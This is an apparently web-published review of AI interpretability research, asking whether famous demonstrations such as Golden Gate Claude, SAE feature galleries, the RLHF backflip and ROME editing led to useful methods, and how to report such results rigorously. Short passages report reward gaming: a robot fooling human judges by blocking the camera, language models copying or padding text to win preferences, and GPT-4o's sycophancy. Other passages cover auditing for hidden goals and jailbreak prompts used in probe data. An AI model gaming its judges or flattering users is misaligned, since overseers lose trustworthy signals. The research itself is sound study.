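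The New York Times also reported the work that week, in an article that Deccan Herald republished. It attributed the phrase "major breakthrough" to Anthropic's researchers and quoted Jacob Andreas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had reviewed a summary of the research and saw it as a hopeful sign. Olah, who led the research, cautioned that interpretability was still far from solved. He said the largest models probably contain billions of features, while his team had found roughly 10 million, and that finding them all would cost more than most companies could afford. Even a complete list wouldn't fully explain how a model works.

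Olah also told the newspaper that the findings could help companies control their models, and that opening the black box even slightly could make companies, regulators and the public more confident that AI can be controlled. More confidence helps only if control has also improved, which the paper hadn't shown. He told TIME that really understanding these systems "would require a lot of progress".

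Some of the caution disappeared as the story spread. GZERO Media wrote that the work offered hope that companies "will soon have much more control over their creations", and attributed the idea to Andreas's comments in The New York Times. In the quotation in The Times, Andreas said that understanding models will help people recognise problems and build better tools for controlling them, but didn't say when.

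Attribution graphs had a similar reception the following year. Fortune (2025) wrote that tracing a model's reasoning opens new possibilities for auditing AI systems. It quoted Josh Batson of Anthropic, who said the team's techniques found no evidence of the calculations Claude claims to have done on easy questions. This is weak evidence that no calculation took place unless the techniques would usually detect one.

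### The claim that the black box had been opened

In a letter to President Biden and in evidence to the British Parliament, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

If Anyone Builds It describes how quickly two of the claim's backers abandoned it once people questioned it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had made the same claim to the US Senate, conceded that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it. As far as the website's writers know, nobody has corrected the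 claim with either government.

Anthropic's best-known demonstrations came too late to have caused this episode, though people sometimes cite it as a consequence of the company's demonstrations. McNamara (2023), in *Open Source AI*, discussed the letter to Biden on 3 November 2023, more than six months before *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Golden Gate Claude. The British evidence went to a House of Lords committee, which had published its report by 2 February 2024, according to Air Street Press.

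Anthropic's earlier work could have played a part. In October 2023, about a month before the letter, the company published features from a tiny one-layer language model. However, the disputed sentence doesn't name any research, and nothing on record shows that its writers had Anthropic in mind. They also had a reason to make the claim whether or not they had seen a demonstration. The sentence concludes that the supposed advances ensure "the integrity of open-source code models". Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* defends open-source AI as essential to academic research and warns that overbearing regulation would weaken Western leadership.

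### Does Anthropic share the blame?

On the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, an interpretability researcher publicly argued that the way Anthropic presents its work has consequences. The researcher praised the experiments but thought the company was relying on hand-picked examples and overselling them in the name of safety, and suspected that this had contributed to Andreessen Horowitz's claim.

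Other researchers replied that this was unfair. They argued that Anthropic had said clearly that interpretability was far from solved, and that a company that misleads a government is itself to blame. One of them quoted Olah as telling The New York Times that many challenges remained, but that the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. This is an odd quotation to use in Anthropic's defence, because a hurried reader could easily remember only the second half.

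The critic agreed that Olah and his colleagues explain well what remains to be done, but thought their headline claims contributed to the misunderstanding. One of these, "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", leaves out how many features are interpretable. A specialist may read it as claiming that some are, while a policy adviser will probably assume that most are. Adding a number would prevent this without making the sentence much longer.

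The defenders have the better case on the Andreessen Horowitz claim. Only the work on the one-layer model was early enough to have influenced it, and a statement about a toy model doesn't justify telling a president that the problem has been solved. Nanda said the claim was outside the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation. If he is right, more careful wording from Anthropic probably wouldn't have prevented it. The critic's broader complaint about headline claims doesn't depend on this example.

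One defender of eye-catching results argued that they build excitement about interpretability, and that it was important to learn whether the method would work on a large model. Outside researchers could run many of the missing tests, but they couldn't afford to repeat the work at that scale. Outside groups have indeed done much of the later testing, on smaller open models. The critic replied that Anthropic could at least have chosen a set of changes in advance, tried to make them with its features, and compared the results with existing methods.

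### Where the resources went

It's easy to list projects and investments that came after a famous demonstration, but much harder to show that the demonstration caused them. The best evidence would be a decision-maker's own account of what changed their mind.

The closest example is Anthropic's move from the one-layer model to Claude, where, by the researchers' own account, an early result led to a large commitment. Templeton and colleagues write that the earlier result left a major concern that the method might not work on large models, and that making it work at that scale then became a major priority for the team. Much of the new work tested whether the result would hold up. But the people who set this priority had also produced the earlier result, so the case is weak evidence about how demonstrations persuade outsiders.

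It is less clear whether Golden Gate Claude influenced Google DeepMind. At the end of July 2024, about ten weeks after *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the company released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. But DeepMind researchers had already published work on SAEs that spring, and a project of this size had probably started before May. The company may have been responding to the same promising early results as Anthropic rather than to Golden Gate Claude. Its interpretability team later gave SAEs a lower priority.

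Goodfire let the public try steering models with features. In April 2025 it announced a $50 million funding round, with Anthropic among the investors. Demonstrations are part of the company's appeal. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, mentions Goodfire's "successful model editing demonstrations", along with its work on a DNA model, the strength of its team, and the argument that people will need interpretability as AI takes on more important roles. Any of these could have attracted investors.

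In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company was putting more effort into interpretability and investing in start-ups in the field. His reasons included recent progress and the danger of building powerful systems that nobody understands. He also wrote that what he had seen at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had influenced his views. He had watched this research develop for years, so he probably didn't need the Golden Gate Claude demonstration to persuade him.

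Some people wanted to spend heavily on interpretability long before any of these demonstrations. *If Anyone Builds It* says that about a decade ago its writers urged a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way. The foundation didn't. They guess that in early 2025 the field received only about 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. If that is even roughly right, the demonstrations haven't diverted much money from the rest of AI, though they may have influenced which interpretability methods got funding.

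They recommended interpretability research partly because a grantmaker could judge its quality more easily than that of other AI safety work. Judging quality is harder when the applicants choose which examples the grantmaker sees.

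## How often did a striking demonstration predict a useful method?

Anyone deciding whether to fund a method because of a demonstration would want to know how similar decisions turned out. To compare past cases fairly, it helps to record the same four things about each: what the researchers showed, what wider use they or others claimed, how the method did in an early systematic test against a baseline, and who uses it now. Test results and present use can differ, because a method may lose to a baseline on its intended task and still become useful for something else.

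### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In June 2017, OpenAI released a video of a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips. The researchers taught it only by watching pairs of short clips and picking the one that looked more like a backflip.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe how this works. The robot starts by moving at random. A person compares two clips, each one or two seconds long, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of movement the person chooses. If the scores in clips A and B add up to $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

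$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

If clip A's scores total 2 and clip B's total 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73%. If the person picks B, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted probability of that choice. Meanwhile, the robot practises the movements that currently score highest, which produces new clips to compare.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the robot trained for about 70 simulated hours in the background. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a backflip they considered much less elegant. This gives the method a baseline, but only for one behaviour, and the researchers judged the results themselves.

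The video alone shows only that the method can work at least once. But Christiano and colleagues also measured the method's performance on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true score from the learner and compared its results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the score. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks.

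The Atari results were mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the method beat ordinary training on the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Q*bert. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it did worse than ordinary training even when a program made the comparisons using the true score. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

Getting from robots to chatbots took several more years, and researchers measured the results along the way. In 2020, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reported that a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human preferences wrote better summaries than a 12-billion-parameter model without that training.

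Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared a model trained in this way with GPT-3 at the same size. People preferred the new model's answers 85% of the time, and still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Steering with SAE features later failed to beat a prompted model in *AxBench*. Developers still rely on training with human preferences, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as so rich that this style of training is difficult to replace.

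The backflip is therefore a clear case of a striking demonstration that came before a very useful method. But in 2017, the graphs alone provided nearly all the evidence for the method. The video added an example of a goal that is easy to judge and hard to write down, the kind of goal the method was meant for.

OpenAI's post also included a clip of a failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object had learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This one example is enough to show that the method can teach a system to fool its judges.

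Language models later learned to exploit human preferences in similar ways. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that people had preferred summaries copied wholesale from the original text, so the models learned to copy. The summarising models of 2020 learned to write as much as the limit allowed because people tended to prefer longer summaries, and part of the models' measured advantage came from length.

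### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

The best-known example of model editing changes a language model's output to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and used it to relocate Seattle's Space Needle to Paris in the same way. ROME changes the weights of one layer, so the edit is permanent, unlike steering.

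To find out where GPT-2 XL stores such facts, the researchers added noise to the subject's name in a prompt, then restored the original activations one at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the name's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs in the middle layers accounted for most of this effect.

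Meng and colleagues treated part of such an MLP as a lookup table. The subject's name produces a key, $\mathbf{k}_*$, and a grid of weights, $W$, turns the key into a value that carries facts about the subject. ROME changes the weights so that the same key produces a new value, $\mathbf{v}_*$. For any other key $\mathbf{k}$, the edited weights $\hat{W}$ then give

$$\hat{W}\mathbf{k} = W\mathbf{k} + s\,(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*), \qquad s = \frac{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top} C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top} C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

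$s$ measures how much the other key overlaps with the edited one. It is 1 for the Eiffel Tower itself and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible.

Suppose a value has two numbers, one for Paris and one for Rome. Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changes the tower's value from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). If the Louvre's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's by 0.1, the Louvre's value changes from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), and the model still places it in Paris. But after six such edits to six Paris landmarks, whose keys each have the same overlap with the Louvre's and none with each other, the Louvre's value becomes (0.4, 0.6), and the model places it in Rome even though no one edited it. Real edits change values in many different directions, so the damage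 is less regular.

Like the backflip, this demonstration came with systematic tests. Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 facts one at a time. ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning 99.6%. On a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without spreading to other subjects, while each rival method did worse on one of these measures. The researchers suggested that direct editing might be feasible, but said they hadn't intended ROME as a practical method for large-scale training.

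Keeping a model's knowledge up to date would take thousands of edits to the same model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested repeated editing with four random samples of 1,000 false facts. At first, nearly every edit succeeded. But as the edits accumulated, they increasingly affected neighbouring facts, and the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at four ordinary language tasks, including judging sentiment.

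Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, the model collapsed. It forgot almost all the earlier edits and could no longer do the ordinary tasks. The researchers traced the collapse to single "disabling edits", which moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as a normal edit did. ROME still retained earlier edits much better than fine-tuning did, but it didn't meet the practical requirement.

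*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) fixed some of this damage. Its revised version of the technique preserved the model's performance on other tasks through long series of edits, although slightly fewer of the edits succeeded. Editing a model in this way evidently does not have to cause the collapse.

Researchers also found that a seemingly successful edit can fail when the model is tested another way. After Gupta and colleagues edited facts using questions and answers, the model failed about 70% of the time when asked to complete a sentence with the same fact. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) sets a higher standard, judging whether whole passages about the edited subject and a related subject agree with the new fact and with each other. In its example of a good result, the model calls the Eiffel Tower a symbol of Italian culture.

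### SAE features as detectors

A gallery with features for deception or scam emails suggests using those features to detect these things in a model. The baseline is a probe trained directly on the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether a sentence was grammatical.

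For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text and trained a probe on those features alone. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier trained on the activations themselves. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

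They then asked whether someone who already had the baselines would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and tested it on another. Adding an option can make the result worse. For example, an SAE probe might be chosen because it scores 0.92 on the first set and the best baseline scores 0.90, but then score only 0.88 on the second set, where the baseline would have scored 0.90.

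With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues hadn't expected SAEs to help much there. They had hoped that a short list of meaningful features would help when data were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, some training labels were wrong, or test examples differed from training examples. SAEs didn't help on average in any of these situations.

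A feature for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English sentences, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Readers who remembered that the Golden Gate Bridge feature worked in several languages might reasonably have expected this one to work in French too.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. In their main comparison, each probe used only the last token of a text, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, as Anthropic had, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines a good way to use the whole text.

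The same thing happened when they used SAEs to inspect data. One feature seemed to distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT, but it was mostly active on punctuation. This led the researchers to find that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones often ended in a space. An ordinary probe later revealed the same flaw. Another feature exposed ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. An ordinary probe found many of these too, though it was less accurate than the feature on the mislabelled sentences.

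Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that their early conclusions in favour of SAEs were "later overturned when proper baselines were considered". They had hoped SAEs would do better, which makes the remark more convincing. They still saw some practical advantages, since websites already offer labelled features to browse and an SAE can separate patterns that a single probe would combine.

### Google DeepMind and harmful intent

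In the same period, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task closer to alignment: detecting whether a user was asking the chatbot Gemma 2 9B for help with something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs would later be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. To make the task harder, the researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply. They turned others into harmless requests, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from different collections and included jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training set.

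An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse, though the best one came close in some cases. Probes that combined about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected SAEs to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

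The SAE itself had lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than the original probe's. The original probe ranked fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of prompts incorrectly, while the new one got about one in 20 wrong.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in an early version of the training data. They noticed it only because a feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so only harmless prompts contained questions. They cleaned up the data before comparing the methods, and acknowledged that this favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for question marks. They thought they could have found the flaw without SAEs, given more time.

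After this project and other negative results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The researchers said that they would keep SAEs as one of their tools, but that interpretability researchers had probably invested too much in them.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. Even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into meaningful concepts might not produce better probes, because a probe trained on good labels is already well suited to the task. He thought such results should lower people's confidence in this use of interpretability generally, not in SAEs specifically. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that the probing experiment was only one of several reasons for the decision, which also included the known flaws of SAEs and the difficulty of finding any task where they clearly beat other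 methods.

The experiment seems to be poor evidence about whether SAE features match the model's own concepts, but good evidence about how to detect harmful requests. A linear probe is preferable for that task because it works better and takes less compute.

### Eight cases side by side

The table applies the same questions to these cases and to the best-known examples of steering, galleries and circuits.

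| Demonstration | Wider use claimed or hoped for | Early systematic test | Result | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip, 2017 | Teaching goals that people can judge but not write down | Robot tasks and Atari games, against training on the true score | Nearly equal on robots, mixed on Atari | Standard in chatbot training |
| Synthetic images of what excites a neuron, 2017 | Understanding image classifiers | Predicting a network's responses, against ordinary photographs | 82% correct, against 92% for photographs | Research; galleries for language models mostly use real text |
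| Eiffel Tower edit, 2022 | Correcting a model's facts | 10,000 single edits, against fine-tuning; later, repeated edits by Gupta and colleagues | Very good for one edit; collapse after 100 to 1,000 | Research on model editing |
| Circuit for "Mary and John", 2022 | Explaining how models do tasks | Tests against the full model and random circuits | Better than large random circuits, but failed three stricter tests | A standard test case for circuit research |
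| Love–hate steering vector, 2023 | Controlling models without training them | Sentiment and toxicity, partly against prompting; later, *AxBench* | Good against prompting on older models, poor in *AxBench* | Research, monitoring and safety tests |
| Gallery of SAE features, 2024 | Detecting dangerous concepts | Probing by Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues, against ordinary probes | Worse on average | Research and inspecting data |
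| Golden Gate Claude, 2024 | Making models safer by adjusting features | 29 features, with ten typed instructions for comparison; later, *AxBench* | Roughly equal at first, then far behind prompting | Experiments on what features cause |
| Dallas attribution graph, 2025 | Auditing a model's reasoning | Apparently none against a simpler method on a practical task | Open | Research |

Only the backflip demonstration led to a method that developers now routinely use to build their products. The other methods mostly became research tools, which is a success for people who wanted to study models but not for those who expected to control them better.

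The cases differ most clearly in what the researchers measured at the time. Christiano and colleagues compared their method with a strong alternative on tasks that resembled its intended use. Meng and colleagues also compared theirs with strong alternatives, but they tested one edit at a time, and the problems appeared when others made hundreds of edits. Anthropic initially published Golden Gate Claude and the feature gallery without a comparison with the methods people would otherwise have used. There are too few cases for this pattern to be more than suggestive.

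### A forecast made in advance

In early May 2024, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would contain. He made them before that paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out, whereas it is easy to say in hindsight that a demonstration was never going to lead anywhere. The Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves the list.

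Casper gave a 99% chance that people would judge whether the texts that activate features made sense, and a 95% chance that the researchers would steer with features chosen because they looked interpretable. He gave an 80% chance to a hand-picked example of a useful type of task. He gave the other seven outcomes 5% to 25% each, since most of them required SAEs to compete with other methods. For example, he gave a 25% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, which would count as useful only if it competed with screening the training data. He gave a 5% chance to carrying out edits that nobody had chosen to suit the features, such as a random sample from an earlier paper on model editing.

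Casper judged that the paper had done the first three things and none of the other seven. This fits his view that the field was good at producing demonstrations and slow to compare methods, but it is weak evidence for that view. His probabilities added up to 3.74 expected successes, so three was unsurprising. If the seven harder predictions were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that all of them would fail. The result is stronger evidence against the more optimistic view that each of the seven had a 50% chance of success, since the probability of seven failures would then have been less than 1%.

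The list was also about a single paper, and a team may leave out an experiment because it belongs in another paper or because nobody had time for it. Some items weren't really about interpretability. Casper said that using SAEs for more efficient fine-tuning wouldn't count as interpretability research even if it worked.

In a small prediction market, 18 people then bet play money on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The market resolved NO in June 2025. The person who ran it presumed that the answer was no and gave others a short time to object.

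The market's threshold was also very high. Since the first three had already happened, a YES required at least five of the seven harder ones. If Casper's probabilities for the paper had applied to the whole year, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of a YES would have been about one in 1,600. Even if SAEs had succeeded at two or three of these tasks, which would have been a major change, the market would still have resolved NO.

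### Where interpretability has helped

Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, thinks critics overlook the field's practical gains. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives these examples:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing an image classifier to find a better one, which set the standard on a leading benchmark.
- The discovery of induction heads helped researchers to design better state space models, an alternative to the usual architecture for language models.
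- Research on the causes of a model's behaviour improved methods for steering language models.
- The discovery of "register tokens" improved models that process images.

The induction heads example shows that an explanation can help engineers even when it is far from complete, since the standard explanation of those heads recovered only 35% of their effect in Redwood's test. These examples show that interpretability can lead to improvements, but they are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often it does. Most of them owe little to the kind of demonstration that attracted public attention.

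Potts is much less positive about safety, where he writes that he still has no success story. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without identifying a circuit or a feature. If his reputation depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, while investing in interpretability for the longer term.

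Since then, researchers have found more uses for SAEs, mostly in exploring unfamiliar data or behaviour. In auditing games, teams try to discover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and SAE features have given them useful clues. However, Marks, who worked on one such game, says that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

Marks and his colleagues had a similar experience with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, profession and gender always went together. They used SAE features to remove the classifier's reliance on gender without any examples that separated the two. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work too. Marks became less confident that the SAE method would work on harder cases, but he still thinks interpretability has an advantage when nobody can collect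 the right examples. That seems plausible, and the success of deleting words doesn't refute it, because many unwanted influences are harder to delete than gendered words.

The case for SAEs in steering has also become a little stronger, because Jørgensen and Hansen found that better-chosen features can beat some simple methods. Researchers also keep using SAEs, which Anthropic described as a valuable tool in a June 2026 update. A month earlier, Goel, Kauvar and Turner wrote in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that researchers routinely study features, assemble them into attribution graphs and steer with them to test what they cause. This is good evidence that specialists find the methods helpful, though people can use a method routinely without having compared it with a simpler one.

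### Why there is no success rate

A success rate calculated from the table wouldn't mean much, whether it's one in eight or, if research tools count, perhaps three or four in eight. These cases are famous, and a demonstration may be famous partly because of what happened later. Few people would now remember a simulated robot's backflip if human feedback hadn't become central to training chatbots.

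Suppose researchers publish striking demonstrations of 100 methods, of which 20 prove useful. If half of the useful ones become famous but only a tenth of the others do, there will be 10 famous successes and 8 famous failures. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that 56% of striking demonstrations lead to useful methods, when the true figure is 20%. Famous cases can also make the rate look too low, since critics have reason to keep writing about demonstrations that disappointed.

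To tell whether striking demonstrations predict usefulness, we would need both the true figure and the same figure for methods without one. If 20% of methods proved useful in both groups, a demonstration would have no predictive value. Nobody has followed such a comparison group. It would presumably include linear probes and typed instructions, since neither became known through a striking demonstration, and both beat SAEs at the tasks above. But they appear in this history because they succeeded, and there is little record of the methods that had no demonstration and led nowhere.

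The eight cases are also not independent. The feature gallery and Golden Gate Claude came from the same SAE research, and attribution graphs use a method closely related to SAEs, so a weakness in that approach could affect all three.

How useful a method seems also depends on when it is judged. In 2019, the method behind the backflip struggled with several Atari games and had recently been used to train a language model that copied sentences. The Dallas graph, published in March 2025, has had less time to lead to a useful method than the backflip had by 2019.

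## How can a demonstration be tested and reported so that it supports a wider claim?

Researchers can choose what to measure and report alongside a striking example, even though they can't know whether it will turn out like the backflip or Golden Gate Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, finds that existing work often presents carefully selected examples or abilities on which a method does well.

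### Upgrading one demonstration

Imagine a chatbot that invents references. When a user asks for a study showing that houseplants improve exam results, it cites a paper that doesn't exist. After a team turns up an SAE feature labelled "admitting ignorance", the chatbot replies that it doesn't know of any such study. The team wants to publish the two replies.

The easiest improvement is to report the number of attempts. Suppose the team tried 60 features at five strengths each, and 21 of the 300 replies were honest. The unsteered chatbot answers this question honestly about one time in 20, so about 15 honest replies would be expected even if steering had no effect. The team therefore generates 100 new replies at the chosen setting, and 70 are honest, compared with 5 out of 100 without steering. This establishes that steering can make the chatbot answer honestly, at least for the houseplant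 question.

For a typicality claim, the team has to decide what to sample. It could sample 200 user requests for sources that don't exist, which would show how this feature works on such requests. It could also sample 50 features from the dictionary and check whether each one has the effect its label suggests. That would show how well steering works with features in general.

The team should also choose the target behaviour before looking for a feature. If it found a feature that makes the chatbot hedge and only then made hedging the goal, it would show that the dictionary can change some behaviour, but a developer needs to know whether it can change the behaviour they care about. The team first defines what counts as an invented reference and decides how large a reduction would count as a success. It then chooses the feature and its strength on one set of questions and tests them on another.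 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that psychology adopted this kind of advance commitment, called preregistration, after many of its published findings turned out to be false positives.

To test a claim that steering is useful, the team compares it with a typed instruction. It also adds 100 questions that have a real source, and includes a push in a random direction as a control.

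| Method | Invented references (200 questions without a source) | Correct references (100 questions with a source) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 80 |
| Random direction | 112 | 71 |
| Feature turned up | 70 | 45 |
| Instruction: "Cite only sources you are sure exist" | 50 | 74 |

Steering with the feature has a much larger effect than a random push, so the existence claim now extends well beyond houseplants. But the instruction prevents more invented references and preserves more of the correct ones, so steering isn't the better method for this task.

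Showing the failures can reveal a narrower claim that might still be true. When the team reads the 70 references that the steered chatbot still invented, it notices that only 5 are about medicine. On the 60 medical questions, the unsteered chatbot invented 40 references and the instructed one 15, so steering may be the better method for medical questions. Because the team noticed this after seeing the results, it needs to test the idea on new medical questions before claiming it.

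Finally, the team can ask outsiders to predict the results. Suppose 30 people read only the two houseplant replies and guess how many of the 200 steered answers contain an invented reference. The true number is 70, so a median guess of 20 would mean the demonstration made the method look far better than it is. The team could then give other readers the full report and ask them to predict the results on a new set of questions. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the report conveys how the method usually behaves. Casper did something similar for a whole paper by listing ten predictions.

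Many of these steps are standard advice. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors check whether a study used random or complete sets of data, reported negative cases, and tried its method on something like a random network. It also proposes a shared platform for replications and failed experiments, which rarely fit into papers. In one of its examples, two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that each explanation was partly right, but the two studies' experiments were too different to compare.

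Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The imagined team could follow every step above but define "invented reference" poorly, and its precise numbers would then be useless. A checklist also doesn't settle what an experiment can show about causes. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and audits ten papers to see whether they do.

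### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Reporting the number of attempts lets readers allow for luck, but a search through thousands of features needs a more systematic correction. Suppose the team tests 1,000 features for a difference in activity between real and invented references, and 900 of them have no such difference. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 45 of those 900. If it also flags 80 of the 100 relevant features, 45 of the 125 flagged features, or 36%, will be false positives.

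The team can control the false discovery rate by setting the cut-off so that, on average over many such searches, false discoveries make up no more than a chosen share of all discoveries, such as 10%. A cut-off strict enough to make even one false discovery unlikely would miss many relevant features.

One way to do this is to use artificial decoys called knockoffs. For each real feature, a program generates a decoy that is correlated with the other features in the same way. The program doesn't use the labels, so the decoy can't add any information about them. A classifier then receives the features and the decoys together. $W_j$ is the importance the classifier gives feature $j$ minus the importance it gives that feature's decoy. If a feature is useless, its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of negative values shows roughly how many of the positive values are due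 to chance.

Suppose 50 features beat their decoys by at least some margin $t$, and 4 decoys beat their features by at least as much. About 4 of the 50 winning features are then probably useless. The method adds one as a precaution, which gives an estimated false share of 5/50, or 10%. In general, it chooses the smallest margin for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1$$

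In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and used 4,096 sentences to look for those that helped distinguish positive from negative film reviews. With a 10% target, 129 of the 512 were selected. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys won by the same margin.

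Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. A feature with a weak but real connection to sentiment could easily fail the test. He also writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but that limit applies to the average over many repetitions, and any one list may have a higher share of false features.

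Even the guarantee about the average is only approximate here, because it requires decoys that follow the same distribution as the features, and Enkhbayar drew his from a bell curve. SAE features are inactive on most texts, so most of their values are zero and none are negative, which a bell curve reproduces badly. The study also covers only one task, one layer and one random seed, so it is best read as a demonstration that researchers can apply the technique to SAEs.

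Passing the test also doesn't show that the model uses a feature, since features from an untrained network might pass too. Nor does it show that the feature is a good one to steer with. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that data on how features and outputs vary together don't in general determine what an intervention will do. Steering can push activations in directions in which they never vary on ordinary text, and the data contain no information about what happens there.

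In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature ranked first for this task hardly changed that figure, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The researchers disclose that they selected this example after seeing the overall results.

Their systematic evidence comes from four pairs of models and SAEs. They compared the actual effects of removing single features with predictions from the model's gradient (the sensitivity $\mathbf{g}$ in earlier sections) and from a probe. Where a removal had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly 91–97% of the time and the probe only 17–35%. The probe probably scored below chance because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only earlier in the text. Guo and colleagues note that controlling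 selection errors, as Enkhbayar did, does not test the effect of an intervention. The imagined team would do better to shortlist features by gradient and then steer with them on new questions.

### The choice of test model

Researchers can also make a method look better than it is by their choice of model. To test whether a method can uncover hidden behaviour, they often train a model, called a model organism, to have a known quirk so that they can check the method's answer. But two models can show the same quirk equally often and still differ greatly in how easy the quirk is to find.

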